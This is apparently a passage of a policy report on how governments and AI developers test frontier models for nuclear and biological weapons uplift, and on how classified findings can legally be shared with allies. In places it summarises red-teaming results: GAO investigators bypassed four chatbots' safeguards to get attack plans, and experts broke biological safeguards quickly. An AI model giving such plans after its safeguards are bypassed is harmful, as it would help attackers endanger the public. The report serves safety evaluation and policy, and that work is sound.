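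In practice, the classifier raises some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, which summarises many flagged conversations together to give more context. Such a step makes a fairly high false-alarm rate tolerable, as long as a flag leads to a review rather than an immediate ban.

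Anthropic says the classifier has worked well on the share of Claude traffic it monitors, but it has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those were harmful. Its one example of success is that the classifier flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The prompts were deliberately alarming, so this was a fairly easy test.

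The misses matter less if the same person keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of two attempts both going unnoticed would be about 0.3%. The real chance is probably higher because the attempts are not independent, since a person who finds wording that gets a useful answer will probably use it again.

### What nobody has published

The most important missing result is whether any Claude model gave uplift on nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings in 2024, and its 2025 system card confirms that it does not publish NNSA's results. It also has not described the tasks, given the number of testers, or said whether NNSA compared people using Claude with people working without it.

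The same system card gives much more detail about biological risk than nuclear risk. In a trial of planning for a biological weapon, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only basic internet resources. The nuclear section is one paragraph long and contains no scores.

The classifier does not show that NNSA found something alarming, though that is possible. NNSA knows what weapons programmes look for, so it could have written its indicators even if Claude had never given a useful answer.

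Even if the scores were public, they would mean little without a baseline for what people can do without AI. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using public information. The government then classified his work. If a determined student could do this unaided, a model that produces a similar design may save its user time without providing anything they could not have found themselves. Nobody built Phillips's design, and a plan that seems plausible on paper may not work.

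Less is public about newer models. In 2025, Anthropic's risk thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, and no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic may be leaving the subject to the government. Readers cannot tell from the card whether NNSA tested either model.

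### Is weapons knowledge the right thing to test?

Some critics doubt that the classifier is needed. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, written for WIRED, Gault (2025) asked whether it would work. His interviewees included Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and "security theater", according to the institute's page on the article, also titled *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

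Khlaaf is right that a working classifier is not evidence of a dangerous model. Her argument about training data is less convincing, because Morland had no access to secrets either, and a judge still found that he had put together something new and sensitive. The born secret rule exists because people can work secrets out. NNSA is one of the few organisations that could test whether Claude can do so too.

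Anthropic has publicly justified the work partly by arguing that as models become more capable, they need closer watching because they might give users dangerous technical knowledge. This is a reasonable answer to critics who look only at current models, and models have improved since 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports better "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". It also reports that in biological and chemical red-teaming, the model rarely proposed new ideas and tended to return to the same design. It is unclear how much either finding applies to nuclear weapons.

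The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, has proposed a way to avoid much of the secrecy. Its *Research Update* (2026), published in January, draws on workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts at the workshops said nuclear risk was hard to assess without deep expertise and highly classified information. They suggested studying the steps that come before weapons development, namely the physical and computer security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. They worried most about the theft of material that might be usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that released a large amount of radiation.

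The Forum reasons that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material and that lack of knowledge is secondary. AI could help someone gather scattered public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive the staff. Nuclear operators have long published a lot about their work, which was safer when people had to request the information and piece it together by hand. The Forum wants evaluations that measure these abilities without using sensitive or classified information.

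This would make testing easier for allied institutes, because a country can study the security of its own power stations without asking Washington for Restricted Data. But the Forum is too optimistic in saying that testers can "effectively" avoid the secrecy problem. Later in the same document, it acknowledges that much of the critical information about site security and threats is sensitive or classified, and that developers struggle to design good tests without it.

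The proposal also leaves out governments that can already produce their own nuclear material. Their main obstacle may well be design knowledge, as Warren thought in 1979. The Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on strengthening nuclear sites than on the abilities of AI models. Its members have an interest in this suggestion, since site operators would then do more of the work. It may still be right for terrorists, who are unlikely to be able to make the material themselves.

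### Other developers and the 2026 dispute

Anthropic is the only developer whose models NNSA is publicly known to have red-teamed for nuclear risk. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily adopt the classifier. Neither statement shows that NNSA has tested another company's model. NNSA may well have done such testing, because the TRAINS Taskforce includes Energy Department laboratories and CAISI's newest agreements allow classified testing.

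Military contracts are a poor guide to whose models the nuclear agency has tested. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these were for using AI in military work. OpenAI later agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. That solves some of the practical problems of classified testing, but officials can use a model to draft reports without testing what it knows about nuclear weapons.

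Anthropic's position became uncertain in 2026. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 5 March, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

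The order reached NNSA through its parent, the Energy Department. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase out the technology, a period that would have ended in late August. The department does not appear to have announced what it decided, or whether it counted testing a model as using it.

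Other agencies kept working with Anthropic after the order. Intelligence agencies tested its Mythos model on classified government systems, and it found vulnerabilities within hours, an official told Finley (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA partly lost access to Mythos 5. The ban was therefore applied unevenly, and NNSA could have continued, paused or ended its nuclear tests. An allied institute that wanted to rely on those tests would first have to find out whether they are continuing.

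## What does secrecy add to testing for biological risk?

Companies, researchers and governments can do a lot of testing of AI models for biological risk without security clearances, and some of them have published detailed results. Testing for nuclear risk, by contrast, requires secret material at almost every step, from writing the questions to marking the answers. No statute makes biological knowledge secret as soon as it is created, as the Restricted Data rules do for knowledge about nuclear weapons, so a university researcher who discovers something dangerous has not created a state secret. Doctors, vaccine makers and students also need most of the science that could be misused, and journals publish it.

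### What governments keep secret

Much of what governments classify in this field is intelligence rather than science, such as what their agencies know about who wants a biological weapon and where those people have got stuck. Governments also classify technical records of past weapons programmes, including the one the United States ended in 1969, and anything that exposes a gap in their defences, such as a disease their sensors would miss.

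Officials can also classify a compilation of public facts. For example, ten published papers might each solve one problem in a long procedure. If an official lists them in order and notes which methods government scientists have found to work, the list would be valuable to a hostile reader, even though every paper is public. A chatbot might produce a similar list for a private user, which would not be secret because no official has classified it. If the chatbot produced the list during a government test, the government could classify the transcript.

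Marking answers is also easier in the open, because scientists without clearances can often check a biological answer by trying it, using a harmless organism if necessary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one such check, in which the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of the instructions models had written were feasible.

### Question sets and troubleshooting

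The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) describes the report, which draws on two years of testing, as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are changing. The report's simplest tests are two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set. The best models beat that score by about 60%, which puts them at roughly 61%.

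Troubleshooting questions are closer to the help a novice needs, because a beginner often has nobody to ask when an experiment fails. Experts scored 44% on the institute's biology troubleshooting questions, while the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts at giving advice based on images from an experiment. Language models mark the written troubleshooting answers, so part of the lead could come from a bias toward the style of model-written answers. The institute says it is still working on how to check its automatic markers.

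A model that beats experts in a test may still be little use to a beginner, so the UK AI Security Institute also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for a virus experiment. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from chances, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeeded without a model. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, the ratio would mean about 34% with a model, and if 40% succeeded, about 76%. The institute gives the ratio without either group's success rate, so it is hard to say how many more people could do the task with a model.

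### Trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 got very different results with models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The main difference between the studies was that one took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks, from multiple-choice questions to design problems lasting up to 13 hours. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests using the internet but no AI, and novices with models did better than them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting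 risky information despite the models' safeguards.

The novices' lead over the experts may come partly from working longer, since experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study gave novices ample time. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the written and multiple-choice tests. The models also often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that people sometimes ignored good answers or made them worse.

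*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether AI models help novices do biology work. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use frontier models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

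Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models may have helped with growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. That difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the group with models. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

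The trial is weak evidence that models don't help. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. The trial is better evidence that scores at a computer can't substitute for laboratory results, since similar models roughly quadrupled accuracy at a computer but made no clear difference to completion in the laboratory.

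Unpublished British work may suggest otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for the task of growing cells. The link in the British studies may exist simply because keener participants used the model more. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement until the institute releases the details, which it hopes to do.

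The trial's most useful lesson for classified testing is that experts predicted its outcome badly. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed about the trial predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were far too high, and both wrongly put the model group well ahead. The team also expected growing cells to be hard, but it was fairly easy even without a model. When cleared experts read a model's answers in a secure room and estimate the uplift, they are making the same sort of forecast, with no trial to correct it. Nuclear testers have little choice but to rely on such forecasts, whereas biological testers can run trials.

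American weapons laboratories can take part in open trials too. OpenAI announced an evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, to measure how much its GPT-4o model helped experts and novices with safe laboratory work. The tasks would stand in for more complex ones that could be misused. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos described it as a way to learn how bioscience researchers can use AI safely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study with Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to make common bacteria produce a particular molecule with the help of either an AI reasoning model or only the internet.

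According to the pilot, such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. That is a problem for any government that wants results before a model's release. Hong's team needed eight weeks for laboratory work alone, nearly twice the 30 days of early access that the US hacking programme allows.

### What classified testers can add

Open trials have mostly studied the people who are easiest to recruit, and about four-fifths of Hong's participants were undergraduates. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends starting with a credible path to harm. Testers should identify the actor, what that actor can already do, and which obstacle the model removes or weakens. They can then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

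An intelligence agency may be able to fill in those details from real cases. Suppose it learns that a group has a trained microbiologist and a rented laboratory, and has failed twice at the same stage. Testers could ask a model for help at that stage, in the words a microbiologist would use, and judge whether the answer would have got the group past it. They would learn more about the danger from that group this way than by asking hundreds of general questions. But they would have to keep the question secret, because anyone who read it would learn what the agency knew and perhaps how it had found out.

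Classified testers can also use graders who know how real weapons programmes went. Someone who has read the records may recognise a sensible-looking approach that failed when a government tried it, or an odd one that worked. This knowledge probably matters for only a minority of questions, though, and decades-old records contain little about modern techniques. Most of the marking needs a good biologist with recent laboratory experience, who may well have no clearance.

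Testing a model with its safeguards removed requires the developer's trust more than secrecy, though it is often presented as another advantage of working inside government. Hong's participants were ordinary members of the public, and they used models without safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both organizations models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with internal documents and direct access to its classifiers' scores. Anthropic values government testers for their knowledge of intelligence analysis and of how attackers might behave. It used the weaknesses they found to strengthen its safeguards, and later described those weaknesses in general terms.

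Very little is public about classified biological tests. According to NIST, government evaluators regularly give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Two of the taskforce's members, the Energy and Homeland Security departments, have their own experts on biological threats. It is unclear whether those departments finished the roadmap for classified biological evaluations that Biden ordered in 2024, or whether CAISI has run any classified biological evaluations.

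In Britain, the natural place for such work would be the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose site at Porton Down has long worked on defence against biological weapons. It is unclear what part, if any, it plays in testing frontier models.

### Two tests in public view

In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran the best-known recent government test of chatbots, trying to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The test did not cover biological or nuclear weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that each chatbot produced feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours. Two produced plans for bombings with homemade devices, and two for attacks on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted to the prompts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques.

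GAO ran the test once on each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four tries succeeded, which shows that the safeguards can fail but is weak evidence of how often they do. If each try had a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

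GAO says the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That would be a large speedup, but GAO describes no comparison group that planned the same attacks without a chatbot. The result is also weak evidence about biological weapons, because most novices in Hong's study failed even with a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and eight weeks.

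GAO's handling of the results is more relevant to biology than the plots are. GAO redacted details that could help an attacker and did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan, so would-be attackers did not learn which product to choose for which plot. The public still learned that the safeguards of four popular products could fail. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and that they told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

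Government experts helped shape DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026 and that others can run in the open. The agreement behind it dates from February 2025. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that CAISI and other US government specialists advised on what the test should cover and how to categorise the questions. Chemists then wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. If the government specialists knew secrets, they could point the chemists towards the right general subjects without putting any secrets into the questions.

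Scale also measured uplift, though in people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry. They scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one, which was roughly the average score of the models working alone. Zhang and Knight's team found something similar in biology. Sehwag gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so the 16-point gain may be less precise than it looks.

The models' ratings of how harmful a question could be matched the experts' ratings only weakly. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but Sehwag told FedScoop that they found no such pattern. Officials could publish a similar finding about biology without revealing any dangerous answers. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. He has a commercial interest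 in saying so, but nothing about the method is specific to chemistry. Repeating it would take time, however, as this benchmark took 20 months from agreement to publication.

### Which findings need secrecy

The best criterion for classifying a biological finding is whether it would reveal something the government already keeps secret. Many findings would not, even if they are too risky to publish. Those need only restricted circulation, in which named people receive them under a confidentiality agreement and store them securely, but do not need clearances. The table applies this distinction to the main results a biological test might produce.

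| Finding | Who should see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a test based on intelligence about a real group | Cleared staff | The questions show what the agency knows |
| Which answers match a past weapons programme | Cleared staff | The marking confirms a secret |
| Which attacks a country's defences would miss | Cleared staff | An attacker could exploit the gap |
| Questions and full model answers | Testers and the developer | They could help an attacker, and publication spoils the test |
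| A named model's score without safeguards | Testers, the developer and other governments | An attacker would learn which model to target |
| A way round a safeguard | Testers and the developer, then the public in outline after a fix | Others could use it before the fix |
| Results of trials with harmless stand-in tasks | Anyone | Other researchers can find mistakes |
| Trends across unnamed models | Anyone | They give little help to an attacker |

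British practice is already close to this for the findings in the lower half of the table. The UK AI Security Institute publishes scores but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It also reported that its experts took 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute did not name either system, so readers can see that safeguards improved without learning which system was easier to break.

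Private researchers also review the risks of publishing. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to weigh those risks, and the board authorised publication. This seems a sensible check, but the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the board, and its member companies would benefit from evidence that their models offer little uplift. The researchers registered the trial's main measure in advance, which limits how much that interest could affect the result.

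Restricted circulation is easier to breach than classification, and the penalties are usually lighter. If test questions leak, testers mainly have to write new ones. If findings about a closed model leak, they matter until the developer fixes its safeguards or withdraws it. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because once people have copies, nobody can fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. If such a model gives real help with biological weapons, publishing its score directs attackers to it, but keeping the score secret leaves health agencies abroad unprepared. The least bad choice is probably to tell other governments promptly and the public only in general terms.

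Restricted findings may also be more dangerous when combined. One model's weakness at one stage of a procedure may reveal little, but an attacker could use a table of every model's strengths at every stage to choose which model to consult for each. Officials would have good reason to classify that table even if they shared the individual results more widely.

The opposite mistake is to classify ordinary results because they are reported with secret ones. If testers mix ten questions based on intelligence into a set of 300, they will probably have to treat the whole report as classified, including the results for the 290 ordinary questions. CAISI could avoid this by running the ordinary questions first, on an unclassified system, and having cleared colleagues run the other ten separately. It could then discuss the ordinary results with a foreign institute without involving the intelligence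 agencies, as long as its agreement with the developer allowed it.

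## How can a classified finding lawfully pass to another government?

US officials can lawfully give classified information to another government, and the Pentagon does so routinely. *United States National Disclosure Policy* (Batten 2001) reports about 12,000 disclosure decisions a year when Batten ran the Pentagon's international security programmes. It also says that no foreign government is entitled to American military secrets, so an ally that is refused has no entitlement on which to base an appeal.

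Before releasing a finding about an AI model, officials would have to answer six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which agency owns the finding?
2. Is it Restricted Data or ordinary classified information?
3. Has the other government promised to protect it?
4. Does US disclosure policy allow that country to receive this subject at this level?
5. Does the owner consent?
6. Does someone at the other end have a clearance, a need to know and a secure system to read it on?

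If the finding contains Restricted Data, officials must follow the much stricter rules in the Atomic Energy Act instead of the ordinary disclosure policy.

### Who owns the finding, and what kind of secret is it?

The agency that produced a finding normally owns it, and the head of that agency makes the first decision on disclosure, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a Defense Security Cooperation University textbook chapter for officials who handle arms sales and military aid. As an example, Batten notes that a Navy official cannot release Air Force information.

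Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign disclosure of classified information*, an agency that has received classified information from another agency may pass it to a foreign government if the law, the President or the originator allows it. Stricter originator control applies only if the originator has marked the document as requiring its prior permission, according to the rest of the rule in FindLaw's *Foreign disclosure of classified information*.

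Someone must then judge whether the report contains Restricted Data. A report on testing a model for nuclear risk does not always contain it, since a sentence such as "the model refused every question" may reveal nothing about weapons. Officials mark each part of a classified document, and the most highly classified part sets the level for the whole, as the Code of Federal Regulations requires. One sentence of technical detail can therefore keep most allies from receiving a report until someone removes that sentence.

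A biological finding follows the ordinary rules, but it can stay secret for a very long time. If it would clearly reveal key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction, officials do not have to set a date for declassifying it.

### Has the other government promised to protect it?

Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classified information, requires an official who sends a secret outside the executive branch to ensure that the recipient protects it as well as the US government would. A foreign government usually shows that it will do so by signing a security-of-information agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information.

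The United States had such agreements with about 72 countries in 2024, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University. The agreements typically restrict passing information to a third country, require an investigation if information leaks, and limit the classification level of what the two sides may exchange.

Signing an agreement shows that a government intends to protect American secrets. A team of American officials visits to check whether that government can do so, looking at how it vets staff, handles documents, secures buildings and supervises contractors. Neither the agreement nor a good inspection obliges the United States to share anything.

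A country without a general agreement may still be able to receive a finding, because officials can also get its promise of secrecy through a diplomatic note or a memorandum written for one case. That would probably be the fastest way to share a single urgent finding, provided the recipient could keep it secret.

### Does disclosure policy cover AI findings?

The National Disclosure Policy covers classified military information, meaning secrets under the Defense Department's control. A secret annex lists the highest level that each country may receive in each of eight subject categories. In Batten's illustrative chart of three unnamed countries, one may receive Top Secret military intelligence but only Confidential information about research.

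Even within those limits, officials may disclose something only if it meets five conditions:

- The disclosure fits US foreign policy and security aims.
- A leak would not pose an unreasonable risk to US military technology or operations.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
- The disclosure includes no more than its purpose requires.

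The condition about gains favours institutes with information to trade, because Batten's examples of a gain include information that the other country gives in return. UK AISI runs its own tests of leading models, so it has more to offer than a small institute that depends on others' results.

If a disclosure would exceed a country's limit or fail to meet a condition, a committee from the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services can grant an exception. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can vote when a case directly concerns them. In 2001, the committee's decisions had to be unanimous. If members disagreed, the chairman proposed a decision, which they could appeal to the Defense Secretary or his deputy.

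This system suits weapons sales and joint operations better than it suits AI findings. None of the eight categories obviously covers a commercial model's ability to help a user build a weapon. The research category concerns possible military uses, and the intelligence category concerns foreign nations.

The policy does not apply to atomic information or national intelligence, and CAISI, NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security are all outside the Defense Department. If Homeland Security owned a biological finding, it would probably decide under the general rules whether to share it. Its officials would not need the committee's permission, but they also could not look up a pre-approved level for each country, as the Pentagon does to handle thousands of decisions a year.

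### Consent, markings and delivery

An originator usually marks a document to show which foreign readers, if any, may see it. The strictest common marking is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". A British officer on exchange in Washington may not read a NOFORN report, even if she has the highest British clearance and works alongside its author.

The marking REL TO means "releasable to", and a list of countries follows it. Officials may share a report marked REL TO USA, GBR, CAN with the British and Canadian governments but not with Japan's. The marking permits sharing but does not require it, and the need-to-know rule still applies.

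These markings make it easy to be too cautious. An American official who is unsure whether allies should see a report can mark it NOFORN and avoid any blame for a leak. The originator can change the marking later, but someone has to ask, and a foreign institute can't do that if it doesn't know the report exists.

The Director of National Intelligence can change the rule on prior permission for intelligence agency reports by directive, according to FindLaw. The current director also leads the Super Intelligence Task Force, so he is well placed to make sharing AI findings easier or harder.

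Once the owner consents, officials must still deliver the finding through an approved government channel, such as an official courier, and get a receipt. Before disclosing military secrets, the U.S. Department of Defense also requires the foreign government to vouch for the individuals who will read them. A CAISI scientist therefore cannot informally brief a trusted colleague at a meeting of the International Network. The finding may well go first to an ally's defence ministry or intelligence service, and reach the ally's AI institute only if officials there decide the institute needs it.

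The Pentagon also tells its officials not to raise false hopes among foreign governments. Officials need approval before making any proposal that could lead to disclosing classified military information. If the other government is not eligible to receive the most highly classified information involved, they may not release or discuss any of the information, including sensitive unclassified material. If other agencies treated AI findings the same way, CAISI would need approval before offering a finding to another government.

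### The nuclear route

Congress has made many of these decisions itself for Restricted Data. Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Policy of Commission*, bars any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 allows. Section 144, which appears after *Access to Restricted Data* in the Code, provides four routes for such exchanges.

| Route | What the United States may share | Does an AI finding fit? |
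|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear energy | Information on reactors, nuclear materials, and health and safety, but nothing on designing or making weapons | No, if it concerns weapons design |
| Military planning | What an ally or alliance needs for defence plans, training, judging enemies' nuclear capabilities or developing compatible delivery systems | Possibly, as information about an enemy |
| Improving an ally's weapons | Weapons information that a country needs to improve its own weapons, if it has already made "substantial progress" | Poorly, because learning about a chatbot does not improve a warhead |
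| Controls and treaties | What a country needs to keep track of nuclear material and weapons, verify a treaty or set shared standards for classifying nuclear data | Narrowly, perhaps to agree on which AI answers to keep secret |

Each route requires an agreement that meets section 123 of the act. The best-known "123 agreements" cover civil nuclear cooperation. The United States requires one before it exports reactors or significant amounts of nuclear fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). A civil agreement does not entitle an ally to weapons information.

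Section 123, printed alongside *Effect of international arrangements* in the U.S. Code, sets a separate procedure for defence agreements. The Energy Secretary or Defense Secretary submits the proposed agreement to the President, who must determine in writing that it will promote the common defence without unreasonable risk. The agreement then goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, which usually takes longer than 60 calendar days. Congress can block the agreement through a joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

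The "substantial progress" condition is the main reason Britain can receive more than other allies. Britain had recently tested a thermonuclear weapon when Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958 to allow sharing that would improve an ally's weapons. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Joe Pitt-Rashid told a UK Parliament committee that the agreement rests on Britain's status as an independent nuclear power.

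Canada and Japan are close US allies, but they do not qualify for this route because they have no nuclear weapons. Section 144 would allow the United States to give them some design information for military planning, but only under a suitable agreement and only as much as the planning requires.

The act does not name Britain, so France, which also has nuclear weapons, could in principle qualify. But *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024) describes the British agreement as the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has.

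### Does an AI evaluation fit the agreement with Britain?

The two governments last amended the agreement in 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) does not mention AI, but two of its clauses might allow them to share an AI finding.

One clause covers information that a country needs to improve its own nuclear weapons, which is a poor fit for findings from a test of a commercial model. The other covers information that both governments agree is necessary for defence plans, training, delivery systems, military reactors or judging potential enemies. In 2024, the governments added that they understand these purposes to include support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities".

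That addition is the best basis for sharing an AI finding. The U.S. Department of Energy describes threat reduction as keeping nuclear materials away from non-state actors and countering terrorism that involves weapons of mass destruction. A test of whether a model could help terrorists build a nuclear device fits that description well. A test of whether it could help a hostile state build one fits the older purpose of judging potential enemies, but less closely, because that purpose concerns how enemies might use nuclear weapons rather than how they design them.

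The addition arguably did not create a new purpose. The amendment introduces it with the words "For the avoidance of doubt", and the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the changes to that article as updated terminology. The agreement also cannot go beyond what section 144 allows.

This objection probably matters little in practice. The Energy Department already treats threat reduction as one of the agreement's three main missions, and the two governments decide together what information is necessary. They settle disagreements by talking to each other, without an outside tribunal. If both wanted to share an AI finding about nuclear terrorism, probably no one would stop them.

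Britain could then pass the finding to another country only if the United States authorised it or had already shared the finding with that country. Both governments would also have to review any publication that drew on the finding, so UK AISI could not use it in a public report without American review.

The agreement also allows the two governments to share secrets through other arrangements. They would not need the agreement to share a biological finding, or an AI finding that contains no atomic information.

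### One finding, four institutes

Suppose American testers find that a new AI model gives uplift at one step of weapons work, and CAISI wants to tell its counterparts in the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Kenya. Assume that the first three countries have security-of-information agreements with the United States that cover the finding, and that Kenya does not.

In the nuclear version, NNSA runs the test and grades the model's answers using real weapons information. The report is Secret and contains Restricted Data, so CAISI has to ask NNSA whether it can be shared abroad.

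NNSA can share a classified finding with Britain under the Mutual Defence Agreement. Once the two governments agree that the finding helps with threat reduction, the report goes to British officials who work on nuclear defence. Those officials then have to decide whether UK AISI needs the report and has anyone cleared to read it. The institute belongs to a science department, so it may not get the report automatically.

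Canada has not made "substantial progress" towards nuclear weapons. It is in NATO, which has its own agreement for sharing nuclear information, but American officials would have to accept that the finding helps NATO's nuclear planning. If they refused, Britain could not forward its copy to Canada instead.

Japan and Kenya are outside NATO, so each would need its own defence nuclear agreement, with a presidential determination and a review by Congress. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time either agreement took effect.

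In the biological version, Homeland Security runs the test and owns the report, which it marks Secret. An intelligence agency supplied two of the 20 questions, based on what it knows about a real group, and marked them NOFORN. Homeland Security removes those questions and their results, then marks the rest REL TO USA, GBR, CAN. It leaves Japan off the list because it has never shared this kind of report with Tokyo.

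Britain and Canada can now receive the shorter report if they have suitable readers and systems. Japan has made the same promises as Canada but receives nothing, which Homeland Security could change by adding Japan's three-letter code to the marking. The United States could accept a written promise from Kenya covering this one report, though American officials would probably want to inspect Kenya's security first.

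| Country | Nuclear finding | Biological finding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Reaches the government, but may stop before the AI institute if nobody there has the access or the need to know | Can reach the institute without the two intelligence-based questions, if it has cleared readers and a secure system |
| Canada | Stops at the permitted purposes, unless officials accept it as necessary for NATO's nuclear planning | Same as the United Kingdom |
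| Japan | Stops because it has no defence nuclear agreement to use | Stops at the owner's consent |
| Kenya | Stops because it has no defence nuclear agreement to use | Stops at the promise to protect it |

NNSA might also be able to write a version of the nuclear finding without Restricted Data. That version would follow the ordinary route, and Canada and Japan would have a much better chance of receiving it. NNSA did something similar when it wrote its list of risk indicators at a level Anthropic's staff could read.

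### What is law, and what is discretion?

Congress set the main limits on sharing Restricted Data by statute, so a president cannot remove them by executive order. These limits include the need for an agreement, the ban on sharing weapons design through civil cooperation, and the requirement that a country make "substantial progress" before it gets help with its weapons.

New agreements take time, even between close partners. Britain and the United States signed the latest amendment to their 1958 agreement on 25 July 2024, and it took effect almost four months later, on 14 November, according to *USA*, a written answer from a British defence minister (Pollard, 2025). An ally with no existing agreement should expect to wait longer.

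The British agreement's provisions on sharing information would also be slow to end. Either government can end them only at certain times and with a year's notice, according to a think-tank report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. Both would still have to protect secrets already exchanged.

The rules for ordinary classified information are easier to change. An executive order, which a president can rewrite, sets both the need-to-know rule and the requirement that a recipient protect a secret as well as the US government would. The President can also direct an agency to share a particular finding. Officials below the President have discretion over each country's limits, exceptions to those limits, the owner's consent and the markings.

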